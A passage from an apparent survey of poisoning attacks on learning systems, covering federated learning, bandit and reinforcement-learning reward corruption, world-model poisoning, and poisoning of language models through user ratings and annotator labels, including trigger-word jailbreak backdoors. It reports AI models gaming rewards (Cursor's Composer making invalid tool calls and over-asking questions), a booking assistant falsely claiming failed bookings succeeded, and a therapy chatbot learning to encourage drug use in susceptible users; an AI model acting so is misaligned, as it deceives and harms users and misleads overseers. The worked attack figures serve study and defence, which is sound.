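- Ana: 0.1 + 5 + 3 = 8.1
- Ben: −0.2 − 5 + 8 = 2.8
- Carl: 20 − 3 − 8 = 9

The totals add up to 19.9, the same as the original changes. The server can update the model correctly, but it can't tell that Carl submitted 20. Real systems draw the masks from such a large range that a masked number reveals practically nothing, and they have ways to recover if someone drops out halfway through.

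As Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, this makes their attack easier, because the server can neither detect an abnormal update nor trace it to the participant who sent it. The server may detect that the sum is too large, but it can only accept or reject the whole round. If it rejects every suspicious round, one attacker can block training whenever the server selects them.

The app on each phone can clip its update before masking it, but an attacker who controls the phone can skip that step. Cryptographers have designed protocols in which participants prove that a hidden update is within the size limit without revealing it. These proofs take extra computation, and an update within the limit can still be malicious. The server can also add up updates in small groups and compare the groups' totals, for example by taking their median. Smaller groups make it easier to isolate an attacker, but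 their totals reveal more about each member.

How much this conflict matters depends on whether the system uses secure aggregation. More than half of the industrial platforms in the survey by Chen and colleagues didn't, so their operators could inspect individual updates. An operator that does use it can't simply adopt the low-computation clipping that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend, because the server can't measure each update without help from the participants' devices or a suitable proof.

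### Federated tuning of language models

Gboard's word predictor is a language model small enough for phones to train. Large language models are too big for most phones to train, so federated tuning of these models better suits organisations with their own servers. A group of hospitals might start from the same open-weight model, freeze its weights, and each train a small set of LoRA weights on its own patient notes. A central server then averages only the LoRA weights.

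When ten hospitals all take part in every round, random selection no longer protects the model, and a single compromised hospital supplies a tenth of every update. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups, because the members have contracts with one another and professionals maintain their software. This argument is reasonable for outside hackers, but it applies less well to an employee who already has access to a hospital's training system.

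Clipping is also more complicated with LoRA, which represents the change to a block of the model's weights as the product of two smaller blocks of numbers. In one dimension, the change to a weight is b · a. Suppose that a and b both start at 1, honest changes are zero, and the server clips each participant's changes to a and b separately at 1 before averaging them. One attacker among ten can then raise both numbers by 0.1 per round. After 20 rounds, both are 3 and their product is 9, so the attacker has moved the weight by 8, compared with 2 in the earlier example of clipping. The server could clip the change in the product instead, but it would have to multiply the two blocks for every participant.

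Damage to a language model is also harder to judge than damage to a classifier. The text tasks in Chen and colleagues' tests were classifying film reviews and news articles, where wrong answers are easy to count. A model that writes freely can keep summarising patient notes correctly while giving dangerous advice on another subject. Antonelli and colleagues found that brief tuning on a user's own prompt can weaken safety training, which suggests one way this could happen. A malicious participant could train its LoRA weights on examples in which the model obeys harmful requests, and if the effect survived averaging, it would reach every hospital. The hospitals would probably not notice if they tested the shared model only on patient notes.

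## Corrupted rewards in bandits and reinforcement learning

In most of the cases so far, honest data kept arriving whatever the model did. A spam filter, for example, receives legitimate mail every day, which gradually offsets the effect of a false report. Other systems learn only from the results of their own actions. A few false signals can make a news site stop showing an article, and the site then gets no more clicks on it that would correct the mistake.

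### Choosing between options with unknown rewards

The simplest version of this situation is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines. In each round, a learner picks one of several options and receives a reward, a number it is designed to increase. It isn't given the options' average rewards, and it observes only the reward of the option it picked. Websites use bandit algorithms to choose news stories and adverts.

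Suppose a help site has two articles about the same fault. Article A solves the problem for 80% of visitors and article B for 50%, but the site starts without these figures. It shows each visitor one article, and the visitor reports whether the article helped. A "yes" is a reward of 1 and a "no" is 0. If the site always showed the article with the better record so far, a few unlucky answers at the start could make it stop showing A for good.

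Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, studied a rule that avoids this, known as the upper-confidence-bound rule or UCB. In round t, the learner gives each option the score

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried that option, and picks the option with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for options the learner knows little about. Say that after 100 rounds one option has averaged 0.6 over 80 tries and another 0.5 over 20 tries. Their scores are 0.94 and 1.18, so the learner picks the second one although its record is worse.

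An option's bonus shrinks each time the learner picks it and grows very slowly while the learner picks others. If an option's average reward is Δ below the best option's, UCB picks it on average at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times in T rounds. In a million rounds, the help site would therefore show B at most about 1,230 times on average.

### Making the better option look worse

An attacker can use the same bound to work out the least he has to do. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which option the learner picked and what reward it earned, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. He wants the learner to keep picking a target option that isn't the best.

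On the help site, the attacker might want visitors to see article B because it advertises his repair service. He changes three quarters of A's "yes" answers to "no", so A appears to help 20% of visitors and B looks better by 0.3. The learner then picks A at most about 8 × 13.8 / 0.09 ≈ 1,230 times in a million rounds, and the attacker changes 60% of those answers, or at most about 740. Everyone else sees B, and roughly 300,000 visitors leave with a problem that A would have solved.

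The attack probably needs fewer than 740 changes, because 8 ln T / Δ² is a generous upper limit. After about 300 tries, A's score is down to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so about 180 changes may be enough. Running the site for ten million rounds would raise the original figure of 740 by only about 120, because the number of changes grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The attack needs few changes because it lowers A's apparent success rate. As it succeeds, the learner picks A less often, which leaves the attacker fewer answers to change. If he instead tried to raise B's apparent success rate to 90%, the learner would pick B almost every time. He would have to turn four fifths of B's "no" answers into "yes", which would take about 400,000 changes.

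Jun and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't need to know the success rates, as he did in this example. He can keep his own running estimates and lower each rival's reward just enough to hold its average safely below the target's. The total size of his changes still grows only logarithmically, both against UCB and against a simpler algorithm that usually picks the option with the best record and occasionally picks one at random. In a simulation of ten million rounds, UCB picked the target 156 times without the attack and in all but two rounds with it.

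That simulation let rewards take any value, so the attacker could ruin a rival's average with one enormous negative reward. Under the same assumption, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) further reduced the total change to rewards that an attacker needs, to the order of √(log T). An attacker on the help site can't submit an enormous negative reward, because an answer is either "yes" or "no".

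*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) settled the question for rewards between 0 and 1. Its attacker sets the reward to 0 whenever the learner picks anything but the target. This works against every algorithm whose losses would normally grow with log T, and the number of changes it needs also grows with log T. On the help site it would take about 350 changes by the same generous bound, although an editor might notice an article that never seemed to help anyone.

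They also proved that no attacker can defeat UCB with a number of changes that grows more slowly than log T. UCB tries every option at least ln(T/2) times whatever the rewards are, so it gathers some evidence about a suppressed option. But in a million rounds, that guarantees only about 13 tries.

### What an outsider can do with fake feedback

An attacker needs access to the site's own systems to change other people's answers. Jun and colleagues consider this plausible because large services record choices and rewards separately and combine them later, which gives an insider a chance to tamper with them. Most outsiders can only add their own feedback. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes click fraud in which a bot repeatedly runs searches that bring up a rival's advert and never clicks on it.

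*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) showed that fake records can make a class of bandit algorithms pick the attacker's target option in nearly all rounds, even when each record has a valid reward and the number of fake records is small compared with the number of rounds.

An attacker needs far fewer false answers early on, when the learner has little genuine data. Suppose the help site starts its learner from a log of past answers that contains hardly any about article A. Before launch, the attacker adds 111 false "no" answers. A's average is then close to 0, and by the millionth round its bonus has grown only to √(27.6/111), or just under 0.5. Its score stays below B's, so the learner never shows A and genuine visitors can't correct its average. If the log already held 1,000 genuine answers about A, the attacker would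 need about 1,080 false ones.

An outsider who arrives later and sends a steady stream of fake visits has a harder task. If he always answers "no" for A and "yes" for B, B's average overtakes A's only when fake visits make up more than 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, of the total. This is the same formula, D/(1 + D), that gave the ceiling for the running mean. In a million rounds, he would need more than 230,000 fake visits.

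Real manipulators often promote their own product instead of attacking its rivals. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. It examines when such promotion makes sense for an attacker who can add fake records only before launch.

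False complaints about a rival option affect the learner for longer than false praise for the attacker's target. The learner keeps picking the target, so genuine feedback accumulates and dilutes the praise, but it stops trying the rival and collects nothing to dilute the complaints. If people quite like the target, the attacker can therefore use complaints alone, and the number of complaints needed for each rival grows with log T, where T is the number of rounds.

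If people almost never like the target, however, fake complaints about its rivals are not enough, because even a rival with an average of 0 would eventually overtake the target through its bonus. The attack that needs the fewest fake records then uses two thirds of them to praise the target, and the total grows roughly with T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. For two options and a million rounds, the paper's formula gives about 59,000 fake records, hundreds of times as many as it takes to make the learner prefer a mediocre option.

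### Algorithms that tolerate some corruption

Lykouris and colleagues looked for learners whose performance worsens gradually as an attacker corrupts the rewards more. They measured the corruption in each round as the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward, and called the total over all rounds C. They measured performance by regret, the reward a learner misses by not always picking the best option.

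One bandit algorithm tries the options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. An attacker who corrupts the rewards in a few early rounds, on the order of log T out of T, can make it drop the best option.

If the learner knows C, it can run two copies of this algorithm, a fast one that makes most of the choices and a slow one that chooses in only one round out of C. The slow copy therefore encounters about one unit of corruption on average, however the attacker spreads the changes. When the slow copy drops an option, the fast copy has to drop it too. If C is unknown, the learner runs a series of copies, each used half as often as the one before. With K options, the resulting regret is about K × C times the usual amount.

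Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this multiplication with an addition, making the regret roughly the usual amount plus K × C. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in stages, each about four times as long as the last. It tries the options that seem inferior a limited number of times in every stage, so it never drops an option permanently. It evaluates them using only the previous stage's results, which limits the effect of corruption on later stages.

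In exchange for this protection, BARBAR shows the worse article far more often than the formula suggests. With the published constants and an allowed failure probability of 5%, it would show each help article about 9,000 times in its first stage alone. Over a million rounds with no attacker, it would show the worse article roughly 270,000 times, compared with at most about 1,230 times for UCB. Gupta and colleagues chose those constants to make a proof work. An operator could try smaller ones, but the proof would no longer apply.

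No algorithm can avoid losses that depend on C. Lykouris and colleagues show this with one option that always succeeds and another that always fails. The attacker makes the two look identical for the first C rounds, so the learner can only guess. It picks the bad option about half the time and loses about C/2 successes, or about 500 when C = 1,000, before it can start to learn which option is better.

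Rangi and colleagues reconcile these guarantees with the attack that needed only 740 changes by considering what the attacker knows when he acts. BARBAR picks options partly at random, and its guarantee assumes that the attacker prepares his changes before he sees the choice. To make article A look bad whenever it appears, he would have to prepare a false answer in 60% of all rounds, which makes C about 600,000. UCB has no randomness, so he can predict when it will pick A and make changes only in those rounds.

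An attacker who sees the learner's choice before corrupting the reward has the same advantage over a randomised learner. Rangi and colleagues describe an algorithm for this harder case, but if C is unknown, its regret includes a term of order C². That guarantee becomes worthless once C reaches about √T, or 1,000 when T is a million rounds. Many practical attackers see the choice first. For example, a fake visitor sees which article the site has shown before he responds, although he controls only his own responses.

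Researchers have since extended corruption-robust bandits to options linked in a network, options compared in pairs, and several cooperating learners. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) describes these extensions and adds one for ranked lists, such as search results.

### Checking a sample of the rewards

Rangi and colleagues proved that a learner can restore normal performance by verifying on the order of log T of its rewards, even if the attacker changes all the others. They also proved that fewer checks are not enough.

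Their simplest method verifies every reward during an initial trial period, then always chooses the option that did best and ignores all later rewards. If the site knew that its articles' average rewards differed by 0.3, about 310 verified rewards for each article would bring the chance of choosing the wrong one below one in a million. A site that doesn't know the difference has to keep verifying rewards until one article is clearly better, which takes longer when the articles are almost equally good.

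After that the learner no longer adapts, so it is as secure as a static model but has the same main weakness. If a software update makes article A obsolete, the site will keep showing it. Rangi and colleagues also designed a version of UCB that mixes checks with ordinary learning, but they assume throughout their theory that the true averages stay the same.

Protection is weaker when the number of checks is fixed. If the site can make 10,000 checks in a million rounds, it can measure each article's success rate to within about 0.01. An attacker who controls everything else can hide a difference of that size, and the site can lose up to about 10,000 successes. More generally, with B checks in T rounds, the worst loss is on the order of T/√B, so halving it takes four times as many checks. If the attacker's total corruption is also limited to C and he must act before he sees the site's choice,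 the loss is roughly the smaller of C and T/√B.

All of this assumes someone can find out the true reward. A shop can check whether a click led to a purchase, but nobody can verify whether a stranger enjoyed a restaurant. Ratings given to language models have the same problem.

### When actions change later situations

In a bandit problem, showing article A to one visitor doesn't affect the next visitor. In full reinforcement learning, an action also changes the situation the learner faces next, as when a robot's step determines where its next step begins. The learner searches for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. It values an action by the reward it brings now plus the rewards it makes possible later.

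An attacker may not always be able to impose the policy he wants with a reasonable amount of tampering. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for when he can in linear Markov decision processes. These models describe each situation and action by a list of numerical features, and both the reward and the probabilities of what happens next are weighted sums of those features.

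The test searches for false reward weights that satisfy two conditions in every situation that the target policy reaches:

Q(target action) ≥ Q(any other action) + ε

false reward(target action) = true reward(target action)

Here Q is the value of an action under the false rewards, including what comes later. The second condition means that the attacker leaves the rewards unchanged when the learner does what he wants. The weights are also limited in size. If the largest possible ε is positive, the attacker can impose the policy while the total change he makes to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes (complete runs of the task). He changes rewards only when the learner deviates, and a learner that seems to be doing well deviates less and less often. If the largest ε is zero or negative, he has to keep changing rewards at a steady rate, even against an algorithm with no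 defences.

A one-step example shows how an attack can be impossible. A shop's software chooses a discount of 0%, 10% or 20%, and assumes that profit changes along a straight line as the discount rises. The true profits are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. To make the software choose 20%, an attacker leaves that profit at 0.3 and reports 0.1 for 0% and 0.2 for 10%. But he can't make it settle on 10%. On any straight line, the profit at either 0% or 20% is at least as high as the profit at 10%, so the software will keep returning to those two discounts, and he has to falsify the result each time.

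This robustness depends on the attacker's target. The shop is safe from an attacker who wants it to offer the 10% discount, but not from one who wants the 20% discount, which costs the shop more. The robustness also depends on the straight-line assumption. Software that kept a separate average for each discount could learn any pattern of profits, including a false one that peaks at 10%.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, in which the attacker wanted to make a robot run backwards, a car climb the wrong hill, or a pendulum stay horizontal. These tasks aren't linear, so a neural network first learned features that made them approximately linear. The learned features varied from run to run, and the test sometimes classified the same task as vulnerable and sometimes as robust. The researchers attacked 100 vulnerable and 100 robust examples of each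 task.

| Task | Rated vulnerable: attacker reached his goal | Rated robust: attacker failed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

A rating of "vulnerable" was therefore nearly always right, but the attacker still succeeded in 7% to 12% of the examples rated robust. The paper calls intrinsic robustness "a strong safeguard" in applied systems, which seems too strong a claim because the property can change when the developer retrains the features. Developers can still use it to compare sets of features before choosing one.

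The exact test also assumes that the attacker knows the features and the true rewards. For an attacker who has to estimate them during the attack, the paper describes a method that, under several further conditions, changes the rewards by a total amount that grows with T^(3/4). If that method fails, another may still work.

### Poisoning a learned model of the environment

Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. The agent uses this model to simulate many sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again. An attacker can therefore mislead the agent about the consequences of its actions without changing any rewards.

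*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers a developer who trains a world model on a large general dataset and then fine-tunes it on records from a robot in use. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker changes only the next state, in a limited share of the records, so checking the rewards would not reveal the attack.

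The attacker first searches for a harmful world model, one that stays close to the truth but leads the agent's planner to bad decisions. He then alters records so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the real model towards it. The altered records give a gradient in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would produce the harmful model, and he keeps each alteration about as small as the real model's normal prediction errors.

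Small errors can do harm because the agent chains its predictions together. Suppose a robot's model is normally wrong by about 2 cm per step, in random directions. Over ten steps these errors partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 6 cm. If an attacker makes every error 2 cm to the left, the total is 20 cm, enough for the robot to hit a door frame it expected to clear by 10 cm.

In simulated control tasks, poisoning a small fraction of the fine-tuning data greatly reduced performance. The attack got past filters for unusual records, a method that tracks small deviations as they add up over time, and a training procedure that discards the worst-fitting examples. None of these defences was adapted to this attack, so a defender who knew about it might do better.

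In the main experiments, the attacker knows the model's design, starting weights and training procedure, has a clean copy of the environment to practise in, and can write to the training log. Hu and colleagues defend this as a worst-case test, relevant to developers who build on openly released weights, and they also tested an attacker who doesn't know the exact weights. Their attacker also alters states in the model's internal, compressed form. If the log stores camera images, the attacker would have to find altered images that compress to the desired states, and the paper has only initial evidence that this works.

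## User ratings and behaviour as training data for language models

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply works much like a visitor's "yes" on the help site. The help site kept a separate average for each article, but a language model uses the same weights for every reply. Training on one rating therefore changes the probability of many replies, including replies to people who asked something else.

### From a rating to a new checkpoint

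A developer who trains on users' feedback stores each exchange as a prompt x, the response y that the model wrote, and whatever the user did next. The user may have clicked a thumbs-up, or kept or deleted a piece of code. The developer converts this into a reward R and, in the simplest case, updates the model by

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η · R · ∇log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. A positive reward makes that response more likely next time, and a negative reward makes it less likely.

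Suppose a model has only two possible replies, one plain and one flattering. A single parameter s sets the probability of the flattering reply at 1/(1 + e^−s), which is 50% when s is 0. The gradient of the log probability with respect to s is 1 minus the probability, or 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one thumbs-up for the flattering reply, counted as a reward of 1, moves s to 0.05 and the probability to 51.2%. A real developer averages over many thousands of ratings, tests the result and releases it as a new checkpoint. Users then rate that checkpoint's replies, and the cycle repeats.

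If people compare two responses to the same prompt, the developer usually trains a second network first. This reward model learns to score the preferred response higher, using the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The language model then trains to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Chatbot users rarely compare two responses, however. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, therefore used a third method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

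In all these methods, an attacker who is an ordinary user has less control than the spammer, who wrote the message and chose its label. A chatbot user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model generates the response.

### Cursor's loop

Cursor has described its training on user behaviour in more detail than most companies. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues explain its reward with a simplified version: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

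0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training favours suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. The actual reward also depends on a suggestion's length and other factors. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The simplified reward can also be used to estimate what an attacker would need. Suppose honest users accept a suggestion, such as a call to an obscure software package, 5% of the time. If the attacker's accounts always accept it, its acceptance rate passes 25% once they make up about 21% of the accounts that see it. No attacker could supply 21% of Tab's daily requests, but for a suggestion that appears a hundred times a day, an attacker would need only a couple of dozen acceptances. In practice the model also generalises from similar suggestions, so honest feedback on other packages might work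 against the attacker.

Cursor releases checkpoints so often because its update formula is accurate only for responses that the current model produced. After an update, the stored responses come from an older model, so the company has to release the new model to users to collect valid data. A developer could wait longer between releases and train on older data, but the updates would be somewhat less accurate.

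Each training cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts these into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the new version. If nothing has become significantly worse, the company releases it about five hours after the cycle began. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, Jackson and colleagues found that Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. These are the company's own measurements, and the gains in quality are small, but they could add up because the cycle can run several times a day.

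The model also learned to exploit two errors in the reward. Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success, an attempt with a valid call earns −0.6 on average. A discarded example has the same effect as a reward of 0, so training favours an invalid call whenever the chance of success is below half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

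The second error was that Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote, so it increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited them. The rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues accept that this kind of exploitation is a bigger risk with live users, because a flaw anywhere in the system that collects and scores their behaviour can affect training. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real people who need working code will object, which they say makes each attempt essentially a "bug report".

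The two examples only partly support this argument. The first error persisted because Cursor was discarding the examples that would have revealed it, and the company found the second by tracking how often the model edited. The argument also depends on users noticing the problem. Users will complain about a program that crashes, but they may keep code with a security hole for years, which counts as a success on Cursor's measures. The argument also assumes that users want the model to improve, which isn't true of an attacker.

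Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, where a poisoned update would reach fewer people but meet less honest data.

### One user with only prompts and votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested how much a single ordinary user could change a model by voting on its responses (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025; revised in 2026 for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR). They used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, in their main experiments. One aim was to make it accept an invented animal called a "wag" as real.

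The attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 rated responses in the training set, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. The researchers asked the model to choose between two statements, one describing the animal and one denying it existed. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had included the question that other people would later ask. An attacker who could write training examples directly raised the figure to 97%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed in any of these cases.

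Random guessing between two options gives 50%, so the 51% result shows that the attack removed the model's preference for the truth, but not that it created a preference for the falsehood. The 65% result is better evidence of such a preference.

The attack has to overcome the fact that the model, not the attacker, writes the response. If the model gives the false statement with probability p, the attacker gets to upvote it in a fraction p of his conversations, and each upvote moves the parameter s from the flattery example by η(1 − p). The average movement per conversation is

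η · p(1 − p)

The attacker's progress per conversation is largest when p is one half. It is 0.25η at 50% and about 0.01η at 1%, a 25-fold difference. Hillel and colleagues' attacker phrases his requests so that the model gives the false statement roughly half the time. GPT-5, a much larger model, produced the attacker's statement in 43% of trials, so this step doesn't depend on the weaknesses of small models. But the researchers didn't train GPT-5 on the votes.

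The votes must then affect other people's conversations, which look nothing like the attacker's. As in the spam filter, this effect depends on the dot product of gradients. An upvote raises the probability of every token in the response, given everything before it. If the attacker's conversation contains the question "What is a wag?", its gradient overlaps with the gradient for the same question asked alone. This probably explains why including the question raised the result from 51% to 65%.

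The same reasoning explains why honest ratings gave little protection. Ratings of recipes or holiday plans have gradients nearly unrelated to the attacker's, so they neither strengthen nor cancel his change. They don't dilute it much either, because training uses every record, so honest ones add steps without removing any of the attacker's. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

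Honest ratings would presumably counter the attack better if they concerned the same subject as the attacker's claims. Many people ask about the stock market, and some would vote down a false report of a crash, but only the attacker asks about wags. The public dataset wasn't designed to include people who would notice the attacker's claims, so these experiments can't measure how much such users would help.

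The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave a poisoned answer 16% of the time. The poster for *LLM Hypnosis* reports 11% for invented animals and 8% for false news with large amounts of data. Few chatbot users ask questions by offering two statements to choose from, so these lower figures better reflect what they would experience.

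It was easier to teach the model to write insecure code. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, it left out a standard security check of a website's identity in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Without that check, someone on the network can intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact. If so, operators should worry more about bad habits than about false facts, and coding tools are an obvious target because they often learn from whether users accept a suggestion.

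The figures so far come from models trained with KTO. With DPO, the model chose the poisoned statement about the animal in 11% of multiple-choice tests and gave a poisoned answer to 5% of open questions. The paper calls these effects comparable to those of KTO, although 11% is far below the 65% measured with KTO. The DPO results still show that the attack isn't limited to one training method.

### Poisoned labels from annotators

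Research on paid annotators began earlier and assumes a stronger attacker. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), a malicious annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to them, and marks the more harmful of two responses as better. The attacker wants the trained model to comply with harmful requests that contain the word while still refusing other harmful requests.

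Poisoning 0.5% of the labels, about 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, its accuracy at picking the safer response fell from 75% to 44%, so it rated the harmful response higher more often than not. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed the same.

The backdoor reached the final language model only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the labels, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. However, 3% was enough if the developer ran the second stage of RLHF twice or the attacker targeted a single topic. The threshold was about the same for models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. In the second stage, the language model writes new responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose or label anything. A weak preference for harmful text in the reward model may not be enough to overcome the language model's earlier training.

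Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the feedback data may be impractical for an attacker. Even that figure holds only if nobody checks the labels and the developer reuses the annotators' prompts, including the trigger, in the second stage of training. But they warn that curation could become harder if developers automatically take in feedback from millions of chatbot users.

DPO has no second stage that could hinder an attack. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data could be enough to make a DPO-trained model give harmful responses to a trigger, but only when the attacker picked the most influential examples. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the responses of one 7-billion-weight model after five passes through the data.

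| Share of data poisoned | Examples picked at random | Most influential examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a random 0.5% of the examples had no visible effect, and the attacker needed about 4%, close to the share needed for RLHF. To find the influential examples, the researchers trained a clean model on the whole dataset and ranked every example by how strongly that model favoured the correct response. An annotator who sees only his own work can't do this. He could try the calculation on a different model, but the influential examples for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models tested. The 0.5% figure is therefore a worst case in which the attacker is an insider, and it doesn't show that any annotator could do the same with a few hundred labels.

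Attacks without a trigger needed much more data. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that even poisoning randomly chosen examples with a trigger worked better than poisoning carefully chosen examples without one. When a trigger is present, as with the odd phrase in the spam filter, no honest labels conflict with the attacker's.

An attacker can aim to make a model's responses longer rather than harmful. Longer responses cost customers more because companies commonly charge by the token. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, lengthened a model's answers by flipping 5% of the labels in a safety dataset. They chose pairs in which the rejected response was much longer but almost as safe. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean model to 73% of prompts. The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%, so a developer who tested only for safety might accept the model.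 Choosing the pairs less carefully lengthened fewer answers and raised the harmful share to 13.7%.

### What is known about Tay

Writers often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of users poisoning a model. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft, wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, but he didn't say what the vulnerability was.

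Some of Tay's worst posts were messages that users had told it to repeat, which requires no learning. Other offensive posts weren't simple repetitions, and Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, so it may also have learned from its users. That could mean that its weights changed, that it reused stored messages, or that it responded to the current conversation. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published enough detail to determine which of these happened.

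Microsoft's Tay is good evidence that hostile users will start attacking a public chatbot within hours. Nobody outside Microsoft can say whether the attack changed any of Tay's parameters, so it is weak evidence about poisoning in the sense used here.

### Flattery without an attacker

The best-documented failure of a large chatbot trained on user ratings involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

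OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

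A small change in how rewards are weighted can make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than a plain one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on users' ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 70% and the ratings 30%, the flattering reply scores 0.06 lower overall. If the ratings' weight rises to 40%, it scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or shown what the same update would have done without the ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

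OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was not a fully independent check on the new reward. The reward was based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI says that such tests use these ratings among other measures. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that counts those ratings. A later section covers how developers should design release tests to avoid this.

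The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a quick fix, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattery was easy to notice because it affected so many conversations. A change that affected only a few users would have been much harder to catch.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues had tested that possibility a few months earlier by training Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, the simulated users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use. In another, they asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error.

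When all the simulated users gave ratings that the model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged users to take drugs if they wanted to hear that. The booking assistant said that failed bookings had succeeded, because users rated it lower when it reported the error.

The researchers then assumed that most therapy users would rate harmful encouragement badly and only 2% would reward it. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in that 2% and continued to give everyone else suitable advice. It told the two groups apart by details in their background descriptions. In the main tests, these details suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect appeared even when the details suggested neither.

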